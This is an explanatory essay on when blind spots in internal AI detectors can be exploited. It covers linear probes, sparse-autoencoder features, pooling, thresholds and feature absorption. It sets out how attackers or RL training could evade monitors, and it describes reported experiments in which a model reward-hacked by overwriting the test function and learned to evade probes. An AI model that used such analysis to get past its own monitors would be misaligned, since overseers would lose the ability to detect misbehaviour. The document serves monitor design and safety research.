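# Which Blind Spots of Internal AI Detectors Can Be Exploited

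## How internal detectors work and what a blind spot is

An internal detector is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while it processes text, whereas an ordinary content filter reads the text itself. The detector raises an alarm when those numbers resemble a pattern its builders want to catch, such as deception, cheating on a task or a request for help with a cyberattack. Its main advantage is that it adds little computation, because the model produces the numbers anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a computational saving of about six orders of magnitude compared with using a second language model as the monitor. Google runs such detectors on Gemini to catch cyber misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind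 them.

Every detector of this kind misses some bad cases. An adversary can find and repeatedly exploit only some of these misses, and the detector's average accuracy doesn't show which ones.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called activations. Detectors usually read activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) explains that the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, whether the model is reading the text or writing it. A detector can therefore score a reply while the model is still producing it.

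The simplest detector is a linear probe. Write *h* for the activations of one token at one layer, *w* for a list of weights of the same length, and *b* for a constant. Then

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where the dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. With three numbers in place of thousands, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* = 0.3 give 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score grows as *h* moves along it. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

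The weights come from labelled examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways of getting them. The first sets *w* to the average activations of the bad examples minus the average of the good ones. The second, logistic regression, searches for the *w* and *b* that best separate the two groups. For deception, the paper borrows a design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The model saw each of 306 true facts twice, once after an instruction calling the assistant honest and once after an instruction calling it deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words of each fact and read only the activations over the remaining fragment. Since the fragment was the same both times, any difference in activations had to come from the instruction. The probe learns whatever separates these examples, so a different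 sort of deception may not lie along the same direction.

The builders also need a rule for pooling a text's token scores into one. They can take the last token's score, the mean, the maximum, or a weighted average whose weights the probe learns (attention pooling). This choice alone can create a blind spot. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and sit among 990 harmless tokens that score −1. The mean is −0.94 and the maximum is 5, so with a threshold of zero, a mean-pooled probe misses the request and a max-pooled one flags it. But taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in long documents, because a single harmless token that scores above the threshold is enough to cause one. Kramár and colleagues saw both effects. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while one probe that took maxima missed none of them but flagged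 44% of long harmless prompts.

Another source of detectors is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of features. Its encoder computes

*f* = σ(*W* *h* + *b*)

where each row of *W* belongs to one feature, and a decoder rebuilds *h* from *f*. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and charges for each active feature, so only a few features fire on any token, and many of them respond to one recognizable concept. In the autoencoders that Mallagundla and Patel used, the function σ passes a feature's value through when it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise sets it to zero. Taken alone, then, a feature has the same form as a linear probe: a row of weights, a constant and a threshold. What differs is where the direction came from. No labels shaped it, and a person or another model names it afterwards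 by looking at the texts on which it fires.

Builders can also combine features. The method in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) selects the features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a probe on them. It is unclear whether this beats a probe on raw activations. Mallagundla and Patel list results in both directions, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain for deception. Single neurons are also readable units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do.

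A feature can fail to activate on inputs that its label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined a feature that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short". The autoencoder has a separate feature for "short", and since that word always begins with S, the separate feature can also carry the first-letter information. The autoencoder is trained to use few active features, and this lets it reconstruct the activations with one instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found this effect, which they call feature absorption, in every language-model autoencoder they tested. A general "deception" feature could similarly miss cases that a narrower feature already covers, though an experiment on first letters does not establish that.

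### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates and never reduces either.

Bad cases are rare in most settings, so even with a low false positive rate, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If 100 conversations in a million are bad, a detector with a 1% false positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their threshold using a weighted sum of error rates, which counted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the missed attack rate.

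Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC for comparing probes because it needs no threshold. An alarm needs a threshold, however, and a detector with a high AUROC can have poor recall when the threshold is set to keep false positives rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the bad cases at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. McKenzie and colleagues likewise report that their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate.

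The pooling rule, which combines token scores into one score, also affects a detector's performance. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes fitted to the last token lost up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness when the score was changed to the maximum over all tokens. Any claim about what a detector misses therefore applies to a particular direction, pooling rule and threshold.

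### Why average recall hides a blind spot

The term "blind spot" has a fairly exact meaning in research on image classifiers. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a coherent set of cases on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest, by some measure such as recall. A set is coherent if a person could describe it by a shared concept. Without this requirement, the set of all cases a classifier got wrong would count as a blind spot, because recall on it is zero by construction. Yet those cases might have nothing in common, and then nobody could use the set to predict the next error.

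Averages hide blind spots in small groups because large groups dominate the average. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist sort 643 X-rays of hip fractures into finer types, then checked an existing classifier on each type. The classifier detected 98.1% of the fractures overall and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. If it had missed all 38, it would still have detected about 93% overall.

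An invented detector with a deeper hole shows what this means once somebody is looking for the hole. Suppose 98% of bad cases fall in a region where the detector's recall is 97%, and the other 2% in a region where it is 10%. For 10,000 bad cases:

| Region | Bad cases | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong | 9,800 | 97% | 9,506 | 294 |
| Weak | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| Both | 10,000 | 95.3% | 9,526 | 474 |

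The detector's average recall is high, at 95.3%, even though its recall in the weak region is only 10%. Most of the misses, 294 of 474, come from the strong region, so someone reading a sample of missed cases might not notice a pattern. But if an adversary moves every case into the weak region, the same detector misses 9,000 of 10,000 bad cases, about nineteen times as many as before.

If a detector has the same average miss rate but its misses are random, an adversary has no weak region to exploit. About 474 cases in 10,000 get through whatever topic, wording or format the adversary picks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) simulated detectors like this by flipping correct labels at random, which leaves "no pattern for the model to learn".

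Even if a detector's misses are random, a patient attacker can get through, because on average one fresh attempt in 21 succeeds. Real probes also do not score at random. A frozen detector, one whose parameters stay fixed, gives the same activations the same score, so an attacker who finds a miss by chance may be able to send the same text again. The attacker cannot learn from a random miss how to write the next text that evades the detector, but can learn this from a systematic miss, because features of the case predict it.

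### Two adversaries

One kind of adversary is an outside attacker, a user who wants the model's help with something the detector should flag. This attacker can't alter the model or the detector, and can only rewrite the request until it gets through. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights, and can calculate which changes to an input will lower the detector's score. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the responses. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. White-box tests examine the worst case, but an outside attacker using a public chatbot is usually much closer to black-box.

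The other adversary is the monitored model, during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If developers deduct points whenever a detector flags an answer, training also favors answers that the detector doesn't flag.

Wong and colleagues set up such a case with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It earned points when its code passed a set of tests, but a loophole allowed it to overwrite the function that ran them. Using the loophole is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Suppose four use the loophole and the probe flags three. The fourth keeps its full reward, and training makes answers like it more likely. This selection is enough to teach the model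 to evade the probe, even if the model doesn't know about the probe or want to avoid it.

Training can also change the activations that a given text produces, because it changes the model's weights. An outside attacker can change only the text. Wong and colleagues distinguish semantic evasion, in which the model shifts to outputs that the probe already missed before training, from representation evasion, in which the model's activations change so that the probe misses outputs it used to flag. A catalogue of blind spots compiled before training can anticipate semantic evasion, but it helps little against representation evasion, which creates blind spots that did not exist then.

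### When an adversary can use a blind spot

An adversary with a given budget can exploit a blind spot if it can reach the blind spot, its search gets a signal that leads there, the bad behavior still works there, and the adversary gains from going there.

Whether an adversary can reach a blind spot depends on what the adversary can change. A probe may be blind to a combination of activations that no text produces, and someone who can only type prompts can't reach it. NIST describes a related obstacle in network security, where attack methods developed for continuous data such as images produce altered inputs that are not feasible in the real system. A model in training has to produce answers that fall in the blind spot at least occasionally, because training can't reinforce answers the model never produces.

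An adversary that could reach a blind spot may still never find it if it gets too little feedback from the detector. An attacker who sees the detector's numerical score can keep each rewrite that lowers it slightly and build on it. Seeing only "allowed" or "blocked" gives the attacker less information, though NIST lists attacks that succeed with only that. If alarms go silently to a human reviewer, the attacker gets very little feedback. In training, the model gets feedback through the penalty, and developers decide how much to give. They can make the penalty proportional to the detector's score, apply a fixed one above the threshold, or drop flagged answers from training without penalizing them.

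Rewriting a malicious prompt to evade a detector can make the prompt harmless. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack prompts as stories, and to catch such cases they used an automated rater to verify that the model's response was harmful. Without this check, a test can count it as a miss when the detector correctly doesn't flag a harmless prompt, and report a blind spot that doesn't exist.

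The payoff from exploiting a blind spot depends as much on the alternatives as on the detector. Wong and colleagues used a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time and erred at random. Although one hack in ten escaped the penalty, they put the expected reward for hacking at 0.8 points, against about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. An outside attacker weighs queries, time and the risk of losing an account against the value of an answer that might be available elsewhere.

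If any of these conditions fails, the blind spot is benign for that adversary, though that can change with the circumstances. A gap that takes 50,000 queries to find is benign against someone limited to 50 but exploitable by someone who can automate the search. A probe that misses requests in a rarely used language may be exploitable by users who write in that language, but not by a model training on English programming problems. Developers can also change whether a blind spot is benign. For example, a probe whose scores they only logged starts to exert training pressure once they let those scores affect the reward.

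Benign blind spots can also cause harm. In the invented example, 474 bad cases out of 10,000 get through with no adversary present. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a real instance in a classifier that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In 80% of the test images that showed the condition, the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and the classifier appears to have relied partly on seeing the drain. Its AUROC was 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on untreated patients without one, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

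## What theory predicts when something optimizes against a detector

When developers penalize a model each time a detector flags it, training becomes a search for answers that earn a high reward without setting off the detector. An outside attacker who keeps rewriting a request runs a similar search by hand. A few calculations show when such a search can succeed and how rare a blind spot it can find, although theory can't predict where a particular detector's blind spots are.

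### When a model can learn from a miss

Suppose a model can misbehave in several ways. Variant *i* earns a reward *Rᵢ* before any penalty, the detector flags it with probability *dᵢ*, and each alarm costs *c* points. On average the variant earns

*Rᵢ* − *c* · *dᵢ*

If the detector's misses are random, *dᵢ* has the same value *r* for every bad variant. The expected penalty is then *c* · *r* however the model misbehaves, so it cancels out when comparing two bad variants. Training against such a detector can only affect whether the model misbehaves at all. The detector also flags harmless answers, at the false positive rate *f*, so the penalty lowers the expected reward for misbehaving relative to behaving by *c*(*r* − *f*). Misbehaving is no longer the better option when this amount exceeds the extra reward it earns before the penalty.

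The difference *r* − *f* is called Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed its role in a simplified model of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. In their model, the checker's verdict is the whole reward, and its error rates depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. Bad answers die out if the index is positive and take over if it is negative. Otherwise, errors affect only the speed of training, and an index of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. When they trained a small model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

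That result is too optimistic for reward hacking, because the hack itself raises the score. With a recall of 95.3% and a false positive rate of 1%, the index is 0.943, but a one-point penalty still won't deter a hack that scores two points more than an honest attempt.

It also matters how the reward for a flagged hack compares with the reward for an honest failure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of the language model Beam used a second model to judge solutions that had passed their tests. A solution flagged as a hack received the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. On a problem the model can't solve, hacking under this rule earns the same reward as an honest attempt if the judge catches it and more if the judge doesn't. Even random misses therefore give the model a reason to hack. The judge read code, but the same reasoning applies to a detector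 that reads activations. Developers can remove the incentive to hack by scoring flagged hacks far enough below honest failures.

With systematic misses, *dᵢ* differs between variants, and so does the expected penalty. The invented detector from the previous section has a recall of 97% in its strong region and 10% in its weak one. If each alarm deducts one point, a bad answer loses an average of 0.97 points in the strong region and 0.10 in the weak one. Two hacks that fool the tests equally well, one in each region, therefore differ by 0.87 points in expected reward.

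An update rule that Rad and colleagues discuss shows how fast such a difference can take effect. The rule multiplies each answer's probability by *e* raised to (step size × advantage), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With a step size of 0.1, the odds of a weak-region hack against a strong-region hack grow by about 9% per update. If the odds start at 2 to 98, the two kinds of hack become equally likely after about 45 updates. If the detector instead missed the same overall share of hacks at random, the odds would stay at 2 to 98, apart from luck.

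The luck comes from small samples. Among 16 answers to a prompt, one variant will often escape detection more often than another by chance, and training will reinforce the luckier one. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations. The drift shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per prompt, so four times as many answers halve it. Drift can make a variant common, but if the detector's misses are random, that variant is no more likely to escape detection than the one it replaced.

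### Different answers or different activations

The calculation above treats each answer's chance of detection as fixed. For an internal detector it isn't, because training changes the activations that the detector reads. An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, separates the two effects. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

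Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω · Δ*s*]

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait gained probability. In the second term, Δ*s* is how much the update changed the trait in the same answer, and E is the average over the model's answers.

Here the trait is the internal detector's score on bad answers. Suppose half of them score 3 and half score 1, for an average of 2. An update shifts the shares to 40% and 60%, so ω is 0.8 for the first group and 1.2 for the second, and the covariance is −0.2. If the update also lowers every answer's score by 0.5, the second term adds −0.5, and the average falls to 1.3. The covariance is semantic evasion, a shift toward texts that already scored low. The second term is representation evasion, in which the same texts come to score lower. A filter that reads only text gives a fixed text a fixed score, so its second term is always zero and training can't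 evade it this way.

Soubki and colleagues found that the covariance tracked real training well. In an artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that didn't affect the reward rose when it was positively correlated with answer quality and fell when the correlation was negative. In a language model with half a billion parameters, the covariance closely predicted changes in how much a user's wrong hints swayed the model's answers to arithmetic questions. But these tests provide little evidence about representation evasion, because when the researchers measured traits in activations, they trained only the layers above the one they were reading, which made the second term zero by design. The equation correctly accounts for a change in activations after it has happened, but doesn't predict how quickly it will happen.

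### Repeated attempts

Even random misses help an adversary who can keep trying. At a recall of 95.3%, the probability that the detector catches all of 20 independent attempts is 0.953²⁰, or about 38%. An attacker who faces no penalty for failed attempts therefore has about a 62% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and over 99% in 100.

The 62% chance of success holds only if misses are independent and a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. If the first alarm closes the attacker's account, only an attacker whose first try succeeds gets a second, so the chance of any success falls to 4.7%. Real misses also cluster. With the invented detector, an attacker who sends 20 requests from the strong region has a 46% chance of getting one through, and an attacker in the weak region is almost certain to succeed. If 2% of attackers land in the weak region without knowing it,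 the average chance of success is about 47%. Compared with independent misses, clustering therefore lowers the chance of success for attackers who choose blindly, but makes success almost certain for an attacker who knows where the weak region is.

### How rare a blind spot a search can find

If each answer has probability *p* of falling in a blind spot, then *N* independent answers hit it at least once with probability

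1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, a training run lasted 400 steps with 256 answers per step, or 102,400 answers in total. A blind spot that the model enters once in 100,000 answers (*p* = 0.00001) has about a 64% chance of appearing in such a run. For a 95% chance, *p* has to be about 0.00003.

The same formula applies to an outside attacker, with *N* as the number of queries. If one rewrite in 50,000 lands in the blind spot, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding it with 50 queries and a 63% chance with 50,000.

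The formula is only a rough guide for training, because *p* changes as the model learns. *p* is how often the model misbehaves multiplied by the share of that misbehavior that falls in the blind spot. A model that uses a loophole in 0.05% of its answers, with 2% of those in the blind spot, starts at *p* = 0.00001. If penalties eliminate the loophole early, *p* drops before the model has produced many more samples, and 64% is too high. If training also rewards something that often goes with the blind spot, such as long explanations, *p* rises and 64% is too low.

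Sampling one evasive answer may also not be enough, because the next update makes that answer and similar ones more likely, but later updates can undo the gain. If the penalty depends on the detector's numerical score, however, training can reach the blind spot gradually. Suppose an evasive answer needs three unusual features, each of which appears independently in 1% of answers. All three appear together in one answer in a million, so a run of 102,400 answers has only a 10% chance of producing one. But if each feature lowers the score a little, training can reinforce the first feature, which appears two or three times on average in a batch of 256, and then add the others. A fixed penalty above a threshold doesn't allow this when answers with one or two of the features still score above the threshold.

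In the limiting case, the model never enters the blind spot. In Rad and colleagues' theoretical model, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and in Soubki and colleagues' artificial setting, a trait that no answer showed could not change. These results offer limited reassurance about real language models. A language model usually gives every string of tokens some probability, however small, so "zero" in practice means too rare to sample. All answers also share the same weights, so reinforcing one kind can raise the probability of another kind that the model has never produced.

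The number of different tasks a strategy works in could matter as much as its starting probability. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which reasoning about what earns reward competes with habits that earn reward without such reasoning, and finds that more diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) uses a quantitative framework for the pressures that make traits spread, and predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favors strategies that work across environments. This prediction concerns strategies in general, but if it carries over to detectors, a blind spot that any task can reach, such as a manner of explaining an answer, would be reinforced everywhere. It could then spread from a much lower starting probability than a blind spot that exists only for one type of coding problem.

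### How much a KL penalty holds back

Developers often charge a model for drifting away from the version they started with. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If π₀ is the starting model, π the trained one and β the strength of the charge, training tries to maximize

E[*R*] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The best possible π has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Treat the probability π(*y*) of each answer *y* as a variable, require all of them to add up to one, and set the derivative to zero:

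*R*(*y*) − β(ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that keeps the sum at one. Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

So each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now suppose a blind spot has probability *p* under the starting model, and answers in it earn Δ more than all others. At the optimum, the odds of landing in the blind spot are *p*/(1 − *p*) · exp(Δ/β). It takes up more than half of all answers when

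Δ > β · ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

For β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the exponential factor is about 22,000, so most answers at the optimum are in the blind spot if *p* exceeds about 0.000045. Halving β squares the factor, so a modest change in β can move the threshold by several orders of magnitude. For three values of β, with Δ = 1, the table gives the share of answers in the blind spot at the optimum and the chance that 102,400 answers from the starting model would include at least one in the blind spot.

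| Starting probability | Chance of at least one sample | Share at β = 0.2 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.000001 | 10% | under 0.1% | 2% | 99.8% |
| 0.00001 | 64% | 0.1% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | over 99.9% | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The top right entry shows why the optimal policy is a poor forecast of a finite training run. At β = 0.05, that policy would almost always use a blind spot that starts with a probability of one in a million, but nine runs in ten would never sample it if its probability stayed that low. In the bottom row at β = 0.2, training is almost certain to find the blind spot, but the optimal policy would use it in only 13% of answers. A blind spot is exploitable only if training finds it and the optimal policy uses it often. Raising β mainly affects the second condition.

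A real training run may also end at a different policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, which spreads its answers over everything that earns the reward. Giving one rewarded answer repeatedly is easier to represent, and a weaker KL penalty favors it more. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction. For detectors, it would mean that training settles on one evasive template instead of covering the whole blind spot, and a person reading the answers might notice a single template more easily.

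GRPO also rescales rewards by subtracting the average reward of the answers to a prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 15 of 16 answers get a reward of 0 and one gets 0.1, that answer's standardized advantage is about 3.9, the same as if its reward were 1. A small difference in penalties can therefore have a large effect, so a developer can't put the raw difference directly into the formula for Δ.

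For internal detectors, the derivation has a more basic gap because it assumes that a given answer always earns the same reward. Training can change the activations behind an answer, which can change the detector's output and therefore the reward. The KL penalty depends only on output probabilities, so it would not increase if a model came to compute the same outputs with different activations. The threshold therefore applies to semantic evasion, while representation evasion could get past a detector with a much smaller KL penalty.

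### Goodhart's law and rare, extreme errors

All of this is a special case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when a KL penalty prevents this. They write the measured reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error, and show that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

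An error has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential *e*^(−*at*) with *a* above zero. Suppose it falls as 1/*t*³. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. If training raises that probability to 1%, the average reward goes up by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms). Raising the probability of errors above a million to 0.001% also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is light and falls as *e*^(−*t*), both changes require about 10 nats.

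Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in the measured reward has heavy tails, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high measured reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and having no higher true value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error has light tails and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

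They then looked at the score distributions of two reward models, networks trained to score answers the way people would, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring strings in one of the models and found little to exploit. Using the best string 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points.

The heavy-tailed case is easy to rule out for a probe when its penalty is bounded. If each alarm subtracts one point from the model's reward, avoiding an alarm gains it at most one point. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with upper and lower limits prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A penalty equal to a probability between 0 and 1 is also safe in this sense. The raw score *w* · *h* + *b* has no built-in limit, so a developer who rewarded a model for pushing it ever lower would have to check the tail of its distribution,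 because a test of reward models doesn't show how probe scores behave.

Ruling out the catastrophe doesn't guarantee the good outcome, because the theorem that predicts the good outcome requires errors that are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error depends on the true value. The true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Both have light tails, and the error averages zero at every true value. Yet nearly all answers with a very high measured reward get it from the error, so their true value is at most about 1, no matter how high the reward threshold is.

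A detector with a blind spot violates independence in this way. Its errors are large for a describable set of bad cases and small elsewhere, and training moves the model toward that set. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence also explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton earlier saw true performance fall when they optimized too hard against small reward models. A capped penalty helps somewhat because it limits how much the model can gain from each miss, but light tails alone are no reason to expect misses to stay rare.

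### How close the misses lie

A low miss rate suggests that an adversary would have to go far to find a miss. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show that for image classifiers this intuition fails in high dimensions. They take a correctly classified image and add random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to each of its numbers. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy images wrong, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

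*d* = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share μ of the area lies. For μ = 1% it is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. But in the CIFAR-10 image collection each image has 3,072 numbers, and noise of this size moves an image by about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. Random noise therefore rarely causes an error, although one lies more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. The noise spreads over thousands of directions, and only the part of it that points toward the boundary counts.

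Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but the ones Ford and colleagues tested came close to matching the formula. The researchers also used a theorem that, under bell-curve noise, at least half of all noisy images lie within *d* of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no curved boundary with the same error rate can put the typical noisy image farther from an error.

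Linear probes look like an ideal case because their boundary is flat. The distance from an activation vector to the threshold is its score above the threshold divided by the length of *w*. In the three-number example of the previous section, the score was 0.8 and *w* has length 2.29, so with a threshold of zero the nearest miss is 0.35 away. A more realistic model might have 4,096 activations per token, with values for bad cases that scatter around their average with standard deviation σ in every direction. If a probe misses 4.7% of these cases, the nearest miss is 1.67σ from that average, and a typical bad case is 64σ from that average, about 38 times as far. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% would increase the distance from the average to the nearest miss only to 3.09σ.

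Unlike the activations assumed here, real activations don't vary equally in all directions. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, the contrast between 1.67σ and 64σ shrinks. Pooling also matters, because an adversary has to push every token below the threshold to get past a max-pooled probe.

The more serious doubt is whether an attacker can reach the nearest point across the threshold. Ford and colleagues assume that an attacker can adjust every pixel freely, but someone who writes prompts can't adjust activations that way. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) set up an artificial visual task and restricted the search for errors to the kind of images that the task itself contains. This removed 90% of the errors that an unrestricted search had found. Most of the remaining ones lay near the true border between the classes and looked like hard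 cases. If text behaves similarly, distances in activation space greatly overstate what a prompt writer can do, though a tenth of the errors did survive. Training is less restricted than a prompt writer because it changes how text maps to activations, but it still has to keep the later layers working with the activations it produces.

Ford and colleagues also assume that the correct label stays the same when the input moves, which is reasonable for a little noise on a photograph. Whether this holds for a probe depends on what *w* tracks. If the model uses this direction to produce the bad behavior, moving along it may weaken the behavior, and the lower score would be correct. If *w* only tracks something that happened to correlate with deception in the probe's training examples, such as the wording of an instruction, a model could move along it and still deceive as well as before.

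## Tests without an adversary: where detectors miss by themselves

Researchers find a detector's blind spots by running it on labelled cases and comparing its recall across groups of cases. In most of these tests nobody tries to evade the detector, so its misses come from its design, its training data, or changes in the monitored model that had nothing to do with detection.

### Feature absorption

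One such gap is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on cases that a narrower feature covers, such as the word "short". Training favors absorption because it lowers the total strength of the active features, which training penalizes. Suppose the general and specific concepts have directions *g* and *s*, which are perpendicular and of length one, and the activations on "short" are *g* + *s*. An autoencoder can reconstruct them from two features of strength 1, one along *g* and one along *s*, for a total strength of 2. If the specific feature points along *g* + *s* instead, that feature alone can reconstruct them with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

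This saving requires the general feature to be off whenever the specific one is on. An encoder row equal to *g* − *s* does this, because it gives 1 on words that contain only *g* and 0 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed that training finds this solution in a toy model with four concepts in 50 dimensions. The general concept was present in 25% of the samples and each of the others in 5%. When the four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only together with the general one, still in 5% of the samples. The general feature failed to fire in exactly those samples, so it fired in 20% of all samples instead of 25%, a recall of 80%.

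They looked for the same effect in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, by having it name a word's first letter. For each letter, they picked the feature closest in direction to a linear probe for that letter. No autoencoder's features did as well as the probes. The S feature that missed "short" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, so a score of 0.81 means recall was at least 68%.

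The feature for "short" pointed only about a fifth as much along the probe's direction as the S feature did, but it fired about five times as strongly on that word, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching it off hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

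Recall varied widely between autoencoders. Those with few features active at a time tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues regard their count as conservative because it includes a miss only if the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

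Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, extended the count to partial absorption and to absorption by several features at once. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild activations from nested portions of their dictionary, had the best absorption scores. This training favors general concepts in the smallest portion. The design did slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction accuracy, so a builder who chose by those measures could end up with more absorption.

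Recall is hard to measure in a real model because nobody knows all the concepts it contains. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts, 10,880 of them arranged in trees where a specific concept can occur only with its parent. They trained five autoencoder designs on 200 million samples each and scored every feature against the concept it matched best. Matryoshka autoencoders again had the best features, and the trade-off between precision and recall reappeared, but no design was perfect. The messiness of real activations can't explain these failures, because the artificial data consist of the kind of linear directions that autoencoders are designed to find.

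Whether such a gap is harmless depends mainly on what else reads the activations, because they still contain the information. Chanin and colleagues counted a miss as absorption only if the linear probe classified the word correctly, so that probe catches every miss they counted. A builder who prefers features could add the specific feature to the alarm. Ideally, this causes no extra false alarms, because the specific concept never occurs without the general one. But it is hard to know which specific features to add, since the gaps look arbitrary from outside.

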